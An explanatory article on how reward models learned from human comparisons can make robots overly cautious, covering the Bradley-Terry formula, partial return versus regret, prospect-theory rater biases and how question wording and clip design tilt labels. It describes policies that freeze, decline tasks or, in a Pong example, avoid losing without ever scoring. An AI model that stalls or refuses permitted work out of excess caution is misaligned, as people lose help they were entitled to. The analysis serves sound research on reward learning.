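# Excessive caution in reward models learned from human comparisons

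## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what counts as too cautious

Reward learning from human comparisons is a way to train a machine for a task whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. People look at pairs of recorded behaviours and mark the better one in each. A program then fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a function that gives behaviour a numerical score, and training adjusts a robot or a language model until its behaviour scores well. The method is best known for training chatbots, but researchers developed its modern form on simulated robots and video games, and they now apply it to robots that walk among pedestrians.

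One worry about learning a reward from human comparisons is that the resulting systems will slow down, stop or refuse more than the people concerned would want. Whether they are too cautious depends on what happens at each step between a person's choice and the system's behaviour, and on what "too cautious" means.

### From pairs of clips to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form. They started from the difficulty of writing a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings. A rough attempt often produces behaviour that scores well and satisfies nobody. People can still recognise good behaviour when they see it, and the procedure relies on that:

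1. The current policy, meaning the rule by which the system chooses its actions, controls the robot or plays the game. This yields trajectories, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions.
2. The software cuts clips of 1 to 2 seconds out of the trajectories (the literature also calls them segments) and shows a rater two at a time. The rater picks one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards a "can't tell".
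3. The software refits the reward model to the preference labels, as these recorded choices are called.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error towards a higher total score, and the adjusted policy produces fresh trajectories.

Most of the raters were contractors who did not know the algorithm, and they took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. Their written instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge each clip only by what they could see in it. For several Atari games, the instructions also described shooting an enemy as "good" and getting shot as "very bad", so raters of those games had a hint before they started that losses matter more than gains.

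With 700 labels per task, the trained policies performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 900 labels, which took less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips.

### What a vote does to the score

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that the chance of preferring clip A to clip B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

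$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Here $R_A$ is the sum of the rewards the reward model assigns to the steps of clip A. Fitting adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

Suppose a delivery robot meets a pedestrian on a pavement. It waits in clip A and passes quickly in clip B. If 80% of raters prefer clip A, the formula gives a score gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so an 80% vote would mean that about 83% of the non-random answers favour clip A, and the gap rises to 1.61.

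The gap measures how reliably raters choose one clip over the other, not how much better they think it is. If 99 raters in 100 choose the waiting robot, the gap grows to about 4.6, even if every one of them finds waiting only slightly better. A policy that simply maximises the score, with only these two options, waits every time, even when only 80% of raters preferred waiting. If 80% had preferred the quick pass instead, the same arithmetic would favour speed, so the formula itself does not favour caution.

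The formula is still in use. Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) fitted it in *CHOP* to more than 1.1 million comparisons of possible robot routes, with each pair drawn on the same camera image. However, their model scores a whole route at once rather than adding up scores for its steps.

### Partial return and regret

The sum that Christiano and colleagues put into the formula is the partial return of a clip. For a clip $\sigma$ with $n$ steps and reward $r_t$ at step $t$:

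$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubted that people judge clips in this way, because the sum ignores the situation in which a clip begins and the one in which it leaves the robot. They proposed regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. Where actions have predictable results, it is

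$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best possible policy would still collect from situation $s$. Where chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues compare the expected result of each action with that of the best action, so that bad luck does not count against a good decision. The Bradley-Terry formula stays as it is, with the negative of regret in the place of partial return.

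Their example is a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one clip, the car starts out safe and ends moments before a crash. In the other, it starts on course for a crash but ends with only a scrape. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the penalty is 1 for a scrape and 50 for a crash.

- The car that is about to crash has lost nothing yet, so its partial return is 0. Its situation has worsened from 0 to −50, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50.
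- The car that escapes has a partial return of −1. A scrape was the best result still open to it, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

Partial return therefore ranks the car heading for the wall higher, and regret ranks the escape higher. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would choose the escape.

Partial return and regret also differ in how they score waiting. If every step has a reward of −1 until the robot reaches the goal, two steps towards the goal and two steps of standing still both have a partial return of −2. The regret is 0 for moving and 2 for standing still. If raters prefer the moving clip, a learner that assumes partial return can fit this preference only by assigning a higher reward to movement itself.

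Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a game in which a delivery van must reach its destination without hitting a sheep. On a measure of prediction error where a coin flip scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. Regret describes these raters better, but neither model describes them closely. The raters had also learned the game and its payoffs in dollars before they compared anything, and raters of real robots rarely get that preparation.

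### What the word "caution" covers

A robot's policy is conservative if it gives up some progress for a lower chance of harm. For example, the robot may keep more distance or go more slowly and still finish its task. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) recommends metrics that can be used to measure this trade-off, including the minimum distance to a human, the clearance from obstacles and the time to reach the goal.

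A robot can also stand still during a task. Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem, which *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes as little or no progress because of overly cautious safety algorithms. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) discuss planners that calculate a safe velocity from the geometry of a crowd. When the crowd is dense, often no velocity rules out every collision, so the planner halts. They add that large penalties for collisions can also make a learned policy more likely to halt. Researchers can measure this by counting halts or by timing how long the robot's speed stays below a threshold.

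Finally, a system can end the task early or decline it, as when a robot turns back to its charging station or a language model refuses a request. Early exits and refusals need to be counted separately, because the usual robotics statistic, the timeout rate, does not isolate them. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) defines this rate as the share of episodes that terminate before the robot reaches its goal, which can include episodes where the robot gave up, stood still until the time ran out or got lost. Christiano and colleagues could not observe early exits in their experiments, because they had removed variable-length episodes so that the endings would not reveal the task.

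A policy that often stands still, ends the task early or declines it is stop-prone, and it can be so without being cautious. The designers of *TASC* (2026), a navigation system for service robots, found that six of eight retrained policies stood still when no pedestrian was present, although all eight navigated normally with one or more people around. An empty room holds nobody to protect, so this was a training defect. (The reward in that case was hand-written, with no human labels behind it.)

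### When caution is excessive

A robot can be more cautious without being too cautious. With ten pedestrians around it, the *TASC* robot seldom ran out of time, but its collision rate was 17.4%. The designers attribute both results to the same incentives, including a penalty for timing out that was as heavy as the one for a collision. They note that a temporary stop is the safer failure among real people, and by that standard the robot would have done better to stop more often.

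Caution becomes excessive when a system gives up more progress or help than the avoided harm is worth to the people concerned. This is easiest to judge when two systems run the same risk and one gets further. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) shows driving scenes of this kind, in which a policy with safety-first training stops short while one that learned to make progress before it learned to avoid collisions drives on, and neither hits anything. If the risks are equal, stopping short had no benefit. A handful of illustrated scenes cannot establish that the risks are equal, though, because a policy that crashes once in ten thousand trips would look just as safe in them.

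Engineers extend the idea with the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where improving on one goal means losing on another. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) scored the recorded behaviour of automated vehicles on safety, efficiency and interaction, and found only 43 moments, or 0.23% of the total, on the frontier. The median shortfall was 0.15 for efficiency and 0.19 for safety, on scales where 1 is the ideal score. By this measure, the vehicles had room to become both faster and safer. The measure is severe, because a moment on a clear road may set a standard that no driver could reach in a traffic jam.

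Even a policy on the frontier can be too cautious. Suppose a robot waits an extra ten seconds at every crossing, which lowers the chance of bumping into someone from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Over a thousand crossings, it waits about 2.8 extra hours to prevent one bump. Whether that is too cautious depends on how people weigh the delay against the bump, and measuring the robot can't settle that.

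The people concerned may also disagree with each other. Speed may matter more in a warehouse, but the same speed could unnerve restaurant guests, according to the 2023 guidelines. According to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo adjusted its cars to drive more assertively because overly passive driving can disrupt traffic. Some observers now compare the cars to aggressive taxi drivers.

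### Where the excess might come from

If a trained system turns out too cautious by such a standard, the raters may have put the caution into the labels. They may be risk-averse, preferring a safer option to a gamble with a higher expected value, or the question and the clip may steer them towards whatever looks harmless. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, argue that people give too much weight to rare disasters such as collisions, and that an ordinary learner may treat this overweighting as part of the reward. So far they have tested the idea only on simulated raters.

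Excessive caution may instead come from fitting the reward model, even when the labels contain none. Knox and colleagues show that adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices between equally long clips, but can determine whether the best policy finishes its task or avoids finishing it. Christiano and colleagues found a different failure in Pong, using labels that a program generated from the true score, so timid raters were not the cause. When they gathered labels only at the beginning of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played extremely long rallies.

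Others see no general bias at any stage, and expect a learned reward to be too timid in some tasks and too bold in others, depending on the clips, the raters and the training. The results of Seneviratne and colleagues fit this view. In real-world trials with a four-legged robot, policies trained on the learned reward kept 16.0% more clearance than policies trained to imitate recorded drives, and completed 42.9% more of the route. A general drift towards timidity should have increased clearance but reduced route completion. However, the imitation policies collided often and seldom reached their destination, so there was plenty of room to improve on both measures.

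## The view that raters are risk-averse

One explanation for an overly cautious robot is that the people who trained it were risk-averse. People give a rare disaster more weight than its probability deserves, and they feel a loss more than a gain of the same size. The software that fits the reward model ignores both tendencies. It assumes that raters judge each choice by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. When a rater rejects a risk that this rule would accept, the software can fit the choice only by increasing the penalty for the harm relative to the reward for the benefit. The robot then applies the exaggerated penalty in every situation. Tung and colleagues make this argument about robots that move among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious.

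### How prospect theory describes a choice

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, found that people give too little weight to a probable outcome when they compare it with a certain one. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give the example of a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. People tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average.

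Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, extended the theory to gambles with any number of outcomes. Tung and colleagues use this version, cumulative prospect theory, which changes expected utility in three places.

**The reference point.** People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some level $r$ that they regard as normal.

**The value function.** A gain or loss of size $x$ has the value

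$$v_{\text{gain}} = x^{\alpha}, \qquad v_{\text{loss}} = -\lambda\, x^{\eta}$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are below 1, so each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. The factor $\lambda$ measures loss aversion. If $\lambda$ is 2.25 and the two exponents are equal, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

**Probability weighting.** A probability $p$ enters the calculation as

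$$w(p)=\exp\left(-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}\right)$$

This curve overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones when $\gamma$ is below 1. At $\gamma = 0.69$, it gives a 1% chance a weight of about 5.7%.

The theory is "cumulative" because it ranks the outcomes and applies the curve to running totals of their probabilities. For a gamble with one gain and one loss, each outcome's weight is $w(p)$, where $p$ is its probability. An action's value is the weighted sum of its outcomes' values. Tung and colleagues put these values into the Bradley-Terry formula and multiply the difference between two actions' values by a factor $\beta$, which sets how consistently raters choose the one with the higher value.

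### A crossing with a 1% risk

Suppose a robot can cross in front of a pedestrian or stop. Crossing has a 0.99 probability of success, worth +10, and a 0.01 probability of a collision, worth −100. Stopping is worth 0. The expected value of crossing is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, so a rater who reasons by expected value prefers crossing. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic in this example and its variations does not come from any of the studies.

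Now take the rater that Tung and colleagues call "T&K", after the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. Both exponents are 0.88 and $\lambda$ is 2.25. The weighting parameter is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With 0 as the reference point:

- A successful crossing has a value of $10^{0.88}$, or 7.59, and a weight of 0.941. It contributes +7.14.
- A collision has a value of $-2.25 \times 100^{0.88}$, or −129.5, and a weight of 0.0568. It contributes −7.35.

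The total is about −0.2, so this rater slightly prefers stopping. With $\beta = 1$, the rater would choose to stop only about 55% of the time, but a policy that maximises the learned score would stop every time.

If a learner assumes that raters maximize expected utility and keeps the value of a successful crossing at 10, it can fit the votes for stopping only with a collision penalty $C$ for which $0.01 \times C$ exceeds $0.99 \times 10$. The penalty must therefore be above 990, when the true figure is 100. The robot then refuses to cross at a collision risk of about 1%, although with the true rewards it would cross at any risk below 10/110, or about 9%.

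More votes on crossings of this kind would not correct the mistake, because a learner can match the T&K rater's choices on them by setting the collision penalty at about 1,050. Both would then turn down every such crossing with a risk above roughly 0.94%. The mistake shows only in other choices. If the robot had to choose between a guaranteed collision with a penalty of 100 and a ruined delivery with a penalty of 300, the rater would accept the collision, but the robot would ruin the delivery because it has learned to penalize collisions by about 1,050 instead.

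At a 1% risk, however, the robot does what the rater would have chosen. Its caution is excessive only if the rater's fear of rare collisions is a misjudgement of the odds rather than part of what people want. The results of repeated crossings favour the view that it is a misjudgement. Over a thousand crossings, a robot that always crosses will have, on average, 990 successes and 10 collisions, for a total score of 8,900, while a robot that always stops scores zero. The operator of a fleet has to consider all thousand crossings, which a rater judging only one may not do.

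The example is also fragile. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of $\lambda$ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. In the example, the rater stops only if $\lambda$ is above about 2.19. The weighting curve matters too. Tversky and Kahneman's own curve from 1992 was

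$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

and it gives the 1% collision a weight of 4.0%, which is not enough to make the rater stop.

| Version of the rater | Value of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| T&K parameters | −0.2 | Stop |
| Same, with 0.61 as the weighting parameter for losses too | −3.1 | Stop |
| Same as T&K, with the 1992 weighting curve | +1.8 | Cross |
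| Same as T&K, with a loss aversion of 1.955 | +0.75 | Cross |
| "Strong" parameters, which exaggerate the biases | −8.3 | Stop |

Even the raters who cross are more cautious than someone maximizing expected value would be, since they put the crossing far below 8.9. But a vote records only which option won, so this bias affects the labels mainly where it is strong enough to change the winner or make the choice close.

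### Tests with simulated raters

Tung and colleagues tested their argument in a two-dimensional simulation of corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces. The robot could take seven actions: go forward, slow down, stop, turn left or right, or move forward to the left or right. For each action in each scene, they simulated 50 possible outcomes, using a standard crowd model for the pedestrians' movements. The true reward weighted five features of each outcome: the smallest distance to a pedestrian (0.10), how far the robot made pedestrians deviate (−0.20), its progress towards the goal (0.30), the smoothness of its path (0.05) and the number of collisions (−0.25).

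Synthetic raters then compared the actions, some following expected utility and others following prospect theory with the T&K or the "Strong" parameters. Tung and colleagues trained two learners on these choices. One assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the parameters of prospect theory together with the reward. They scored both learners in new scenes by action regret, the gap in value between the action the synthetic rater would choose and the one the learner selects.

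When the raters followed expected utility, the learner that assumed expected utility had lower regret, because the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters only made it learn less efficiently. When the raters followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the other learner's regret stayed higher.

This supports the claim that a wrong model of raters can distort the reward, but it does not show whether the distortion makes robots stop. "Stop" was one of the seven actions, yet Tung and colleagues did not measure how often the learned policies chose it. Their regret measure cannot fill this gap because it compares the learner with the simulated rater's own choices, biases included, so a learner that stops whenever a timid rater would stop has no regret. The better learner also used the formula that had generated the choices,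 an advantage it would not have with real people. No published follow-up appears to have repeated the experiment with human raters.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a robot that infers a person's reward by watching them act, and tested a wider range of biases. They found that treating a biased person as rational apart from random noise can be worse than keeping the robot's initial guess about the reward. In small random environments, loss aversion was the only bias tested that never made a person's behaviour more informative than a rational person's, even when the robot's model included the bias. For many biases, a robot given the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that modelled only random noise, so designers may not need a perfect model of their raters.

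Chan and colleagues also explain that this research relies on simulated people because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward. If someone refuses a 1% risk of collision, an experimenter cannot easily tell whether they misjudge the odds or really consider a collision about a hundred times as bad as a successful crossing is good.

### How people choose when the risk is their own

Experiments with people can at least show whether the biases appear in tasks involving robots and cars. Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%. Some questions gave no odds, some stated them, and some described what had happened to 380 earlier cars. Half of the questions had an 8-second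 time limit.

Most participants chose to stop in every version, although accelerating had the higher expected reward when the risk was 5%. But some may have stopped because running a red light is illegal and dangerous, which a fine in a questionnaire does not capture.

The second task, stacking cups with a robot arm, involved no such danger. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time. Most of the 50 online participants preferred the stable tower. In the laboratory, ten participants practised ten times before the test and then built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

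The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, only one more than the stable tower. To fit these choices, a learner that assumes expected utility needs only to lower the unstable tower's reward from 105 to just under 100. In the crossing example, the learner had to multiply the collision penalty by ten. When Kwon and colleagues gave drivers options with very different expected rewards, the drivers chose the better one in 93% of trials. If raters make mistakes mainly when two options are nearly equal, their labels will distort the reward much less than the crossing example suggests.

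A maze game with 17 players tested a risk closer to the rare disaster in the argument. Fifteen of them chose a path worth about 0.9 over one worth 1.6 with a 5% chance of losing 10, although the second path was worth slightly more on average. But 12 of the 17 also preferred a 5% chance of 25 to a certain 2, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. Overweighting rare events makes people take more risks when the rare event is good, but in navigation it should usually favour caution, since the rare event is more often a collision than a large gain.

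Other studies found large differences between people. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people to imagine delivering groceries from a shop where some customers were infectious. The safest path took 20 minutes and the riskiest took 5. On a scale from 0 (always choosing the safest path) to 1 (always choosing the riskiest), the average was 0.60. Participants said they gave risk more weight than time, but they leaned towards the faster paths. Suresh and colleagues conclude that prospect theory matched these choices better than two rival models. Their scoring almost guaranteed this result, because it credited prospect theory with the closest of three predictions, which included those of both rivals.

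In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had ten people hold the handle of a robot that would either help them towards a target or push them sideways. A screen showed the chance of a push. One group adjusted to this chance, and another braced whatever the odds, which Lin and colleagues interpret as strong risk aversion. But bracing can also be reasonable. On their scale, success is worth 1 and failure −1, so bracing against a 10% chance of a push is worthwhile whenever the effort subtracts less than 0.2.

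*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) found that ten people in a driving simulator ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. The study inferred their risk preferences from how they drove, not from comparisons.

The choice of raters could therefore matter as much as the average bias. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people in representative samples of the US population. Around half were loss-tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles that lost money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students and people in laboratories, had classed 70–90% of participants as loss-averse.

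In the crossing example, a rater with T&K parameters but no loss aversion ($\lambda = 1$) values crossing at +3.9. If half the panel are such raters and half are T&K raters, the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$ predicts that 71% of votes will favour crossing. The same robot could thus learn to stop from a panel of students but to cross from a panel of the general public.

In all of these studies, people chose for themselves, while a rater judges a machine whose collisions would hurt somebody else. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), people did judge a machine, by comparing possible paths for a car. Annotators without special training gave noisier labels, especially in ambiguous cases that called for a strict worst-case judgement, and they needed worked examples to learn the intended standard. These raters did not start with a reliable worst-case view of safety,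 though their noisy labels do not necessarily mean that they favoured riskier paths.

### When every option looks like a loss

Prospect theory can also predict recklessness. Kahneman and Tversky found that people avoid risk when they could have a certain gain but seek it when the alternative is a certain loss. A robot that stops in a doorway holds up everyone behind it, so a rater may well see stopping as a certain loss.

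Suppose stopping brings a loss of 45, while going ahead has a 50% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise no loss. By expected value, the robot should stop, because going ahead loses 50 on average. The T&K rater values stopping at −64.1 and going ahead at −59.6, so prefers to go ahead, and a robot trained on such votes would be too bold.

Defenders of the argument can answer that collisions are usually much less likely than this. Tversky and Kahneman found that people seek risk when a loss is probable but avoid it when a loss is improbable. With their parameters, the switch comes at a probability of about 22% for a possible loss of 100. Below that probability, the rater would accept a certain loss larger than the expected loss to avoid the risk. To escape a 1% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 1, the rater would accept a certain loss of up to 3.8. The yellow light fits this pattern,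 since only fines were at stake and most people still stopped at a 5% risk.

This version of the argument doesn't depend on how loss-averse the raters are, because when every outcome is a loss, $\lambda$ multiplies both options equally and drops out of the comparison. It also depends less on the choice of weighting curve, since the 1992 curve still gives 2.6 instead of 3.8. But a learner would overstate the collision cost only about fourfold, compared with tenfold in the original example.

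The reference point can still reverse the rater's choice. If the rater regards a successful crossing as normal, every outcome in the original example moves down by 10, so a successful crossing counts as 0, stopping as −10 and a collision as −110. The gap in expected value is still 8.9, but the T&K rater now values crossing at −8.0 and stopping at −17.1, and prefers to cross. Whether this rater teaches the robot to stop depends on whether they regard standing still or arriving as normal, and prospect theory does not specify which. Someone who has watched a delivery robot complete its rounds every day probably expects it to arrive.

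### A finished clip is not a gamble

The crossing example assumes that raters compare gambles. But most raters watch a recorded clip in which the robot either hits the pedestrian or does not, and Tung and colleagues acknowledge that standard comparisons often show such fixed trajectories. If the robot crosses safely in the clip, the rater has no small probability of a collision to inflate.

Loss aversion would remain even if raters judged finished clips. Suppose T&K raters do so and their votes reveal their values exactly, which are 7.6 for a successful crossing, 0 for stopping and −129.5 for a collision. A robot that combines these values with the true probabilities will cross when the risk of collision is below about 5.5%. The limit was 9% with the true rewards and about 1% when the raters judged gambles. Most of the excess caution therefore came from the raters' weighting of probabilities,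 which judging finished clips removes. In practice the votes would reveal the values less precisely, because nearly everyone prefers any other clip to one with a collision, and near-unanimous votes show little about how large the difference in value is.

However, some comparisons leave the outcome open. In the study by Seneviratne and colleagues, raters compared routes drawn on a camera image and considered collision risk, clearance and progress, so they had to imagine whether the robot would hit anything. Even when a clip shows the outcome, a rater may mark the robot down for what could have happened, for example if it passes a few centimetres from a child. The rater must then estimate how likely that was, and the estimate will depend partly on how much they trust the robot.

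A series of clips can also convey odds. Kwon and colleagues showed their online participants five videos of each tower. The stable tower stood in all five, and the unstable one collapsed in four. This works for an 80% risk, but a 1% risk is much harder to show. If one crossing in a hundred ends in a collision, there is a 61% chance that 50 clips will contain no collision. A rater who learned the odds only from those clips would have no reason to vote for stopping.

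## The view that the question, the clip and doubts about the machine tilt the labels

Raters can produce cautious labels without fearing rare disasters. A rater who weighs delays and collisions exactly as the public does can still repeatedly vote for the slower robot, because the labelling task gives them little chance to count the delay. A labelling task has a label asymmetry when harm counts against a behaviour more reliably than delay or lost help does. Designers can create one through the question they ask, the length of the clips, the answers they discard and the pairs they ask raters to compare. Raters may also vote for caution because they doubt the machine's ability, sometimes with good reason.

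### How delay drops out of the labels

Suppose a delivery robot can pass a pedestrian at 1.5 metres or wait 30 seconds for the pavement to clear. A rater thinks both are acceptable but would rather see the robot pass. If asked "Which is safer?", an honest rater still chooses waiting. If every rater reasons like this, waiting gets all the votes, and the learner cannot discover that everyone wanted the robot to pass. The labels correctly answer the question about safety, but it is a mistake to treat them as answers about which behaviour people want. In one robot study, raters chose the "safer or more appropriate" path, a wording that leaves each rater to decide how much anything besides safety should count.

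The length of the clip can also tilt the labels. Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1 to 2 seconds, which can show a near miss but not a long delay. If a robot stands at an empty crossing for 40 seconds, a 2-second clip shows only a twentieth of the delay, and a rater may reasonably ignore it. The reward model then learns no penalty for standing still for two seconds, and because it adds up the scores of the steps, it gives no penalty for 40 seconds either. But short clips can also hide harm. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car near a brick wall, where the clip ends moments before the crash. Short clips therefore favour caution only if they cut off delays more often than they cut off harm.

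Discarding ties can also tilt the labels. Suppose 100 raters compare a robot that blocks a doorway for a minute with one that squeezes through and brushes someone's sleeve. Thirty prefer blocking and 10 prefer squeezing through. The other 60 consider the delay as serious as the contact and answer that the clips are equally bad. If the software counts a tie as half a vote for each clip, as Christiano and colleagues did, blocking gets 60% and a score gap of 0.41. If it discards the ties, blocking gets 75% and a gap of 1.10, because most of the people who took the delay seriously are no longer in the data. Discarding ties never reverses a majority, and it would exaggerate a majority for speed in the same way. Even when ties are kept, the formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so it cannot record that both clips were bad.

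Raters can also judge only the clips they see. Early in training, every fast robot may also be clumsy, so raters compare fast robots that bump people's heels with slow ones that don't, and sensibly prefer the slow ones. These comparisons don't separate speed from clumsiness, so the reward model may give a low score to a robot that passes quickly and smoothly. Fresh clips from the improving policy could correct this, but a policy that has learned to avoid speed may never produce a good fast clip. If no robot in the pairs stops, the reward model has to extrapolate a score for stopping from other behaviour, and that score could be too high or too low.

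### Agreement read as strength

The Bradley-Terry formula makes these effects larger, because it treats agreement among raters as if it were strength of feeling. Suppose 95% of raters slightly prefer a robot that keeps 1.2 metres from a pedestrian to one that keeps 1 metre. In another pair, 60% strongly prefer a robot that arrives five minutes sooner. The score gaps are

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.41$$

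so the extra 20 centimetres counts about seven times as much as the five minutes.

To see how wrong this can be, suppose we could measure how much people care. The extra 20 centimetres of distance is worth 1 point to each of the 95% who want it and −1 point to each of the other 5%, so its average value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Arriving five minutes earlier is worth 10 points to each of the 60% who want it and −1 point to each of the other 40%, so its average value is 6 − 0.4 = 5.6, about six times as much. But if the reward model scores distance and time separately and adds the scores, a robot that has to choose between the two will keep its distance and arrive late.

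The formula would make the opposite mistake if 95% of raters slightly preferred the faster clip in some pairs and 60% strongly preferred the safer clip in others. It leads to excessive caution only where people agree more about safety than about speed. Asking raters which clip is safer creates this imbalance, because nearly all of them can give the same answer even on pairs where they care very little about the difference. Asking how strongly they prefer a clip would help if the learner used the answers.

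### How far the set-up changes a label

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, measured how easily a set-up can change people's labels. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this way of training.) They used the game in which a delivery van must reach its destination without hitting a sheep. Before comparing clips, participants learned that each move on an ordinary road subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. The groups therefore had the same goal, so differences between their labels should come mainly from the set-up.

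The researchers tried to make the labels follow either partial return (the rewards within the clip) or regret (the quality of the van's decisions). They did this in three ways:

- **Extra information.** One group of 39 people saw the partial return of each clip, a group of 43 saw its regret, and a group of 42 saw neither. The instructions didn't tell anyone to use the numbers.
- **Training.** Groups of 10 learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing by it with feedback, and then labelled 50 pairs each. A control group of 10 had no such training. In a follow-up with new groups of the same size, participants trained on the van game but then compared clips from a game about a spaceship.
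- **A different question.** Groups of nine answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the intended rule in the control group and in the group whose set-up the researchers changed.

| Change to the set-up | Intended rule | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
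| Extra information | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Extra information | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question about immediate outcomes | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question about decision-making | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

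Changing a few words in the question shifted agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points, while the question about decision-making had no clear effect. People already tended to judge by regret when the question was neutral, so the decision-making question had less room to change their answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried new wordings in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Groups of 10 people answered either the neutral question, the question about decision-making or "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to the result the van could expect after the clip. The "start with" question raised the labels' match with the rule based on that result only from 67.8% to 69.4%, and the question about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. Neither change was statistically significant.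 On another measure, the "start with" question moved the labels significantly towards regret, which the researchers had not intended. Designers may therefore find it hard to predict how a new wording will affect the labels.

The clearest result about wording has a p-value of 0.016, but the statistical test treats each of several hundred labels as separate evidence when only nine people in each group supplied them. One or two unusual participants could account for much of the difference. Research on moral judgement, with far more people, supports the general point that wording affects judgements. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, in which researchers described a choice in positive or negative terms. The description shifted moral judgements by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals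 to publish striking results.

Raters may follow a rule they don't fully accept. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained one group of people to label by partial return and another by regret, and asked how often they agreed with the rule they were taught, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret, yet about three-quarters of the labels in both groups matched the taught rule. If raters learn to choose the safer clip every time, their labels could look consistent and still misrepresent what they want.

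No group answered a question about safety, and the researchers did not measure caution. However, the shift towards partial return can affect how raters judge delay. In the earlier example, where the robot loses one point per step, two steps of progress and two steps of standing still have the same partial return. A rater who thinks only about immediate outcomes has no reason to rate the stationary robot lower. The reward model can still learn the penalty for delay, but only from other pairs, such as those where one robot reaches its destination.

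The same experiments show how much those pairs matter. A reward fitted to the labels of people trained on partial return performed poorly, even though the fitting assumed that people judged by partial return. One clip ended early in only 72 of the 500 pairs. The researchers suspected that the labels lacked important comparisons, so they added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination and the other was still driving. A program labelled these pairs from the true payoffs. The learned rewards then led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

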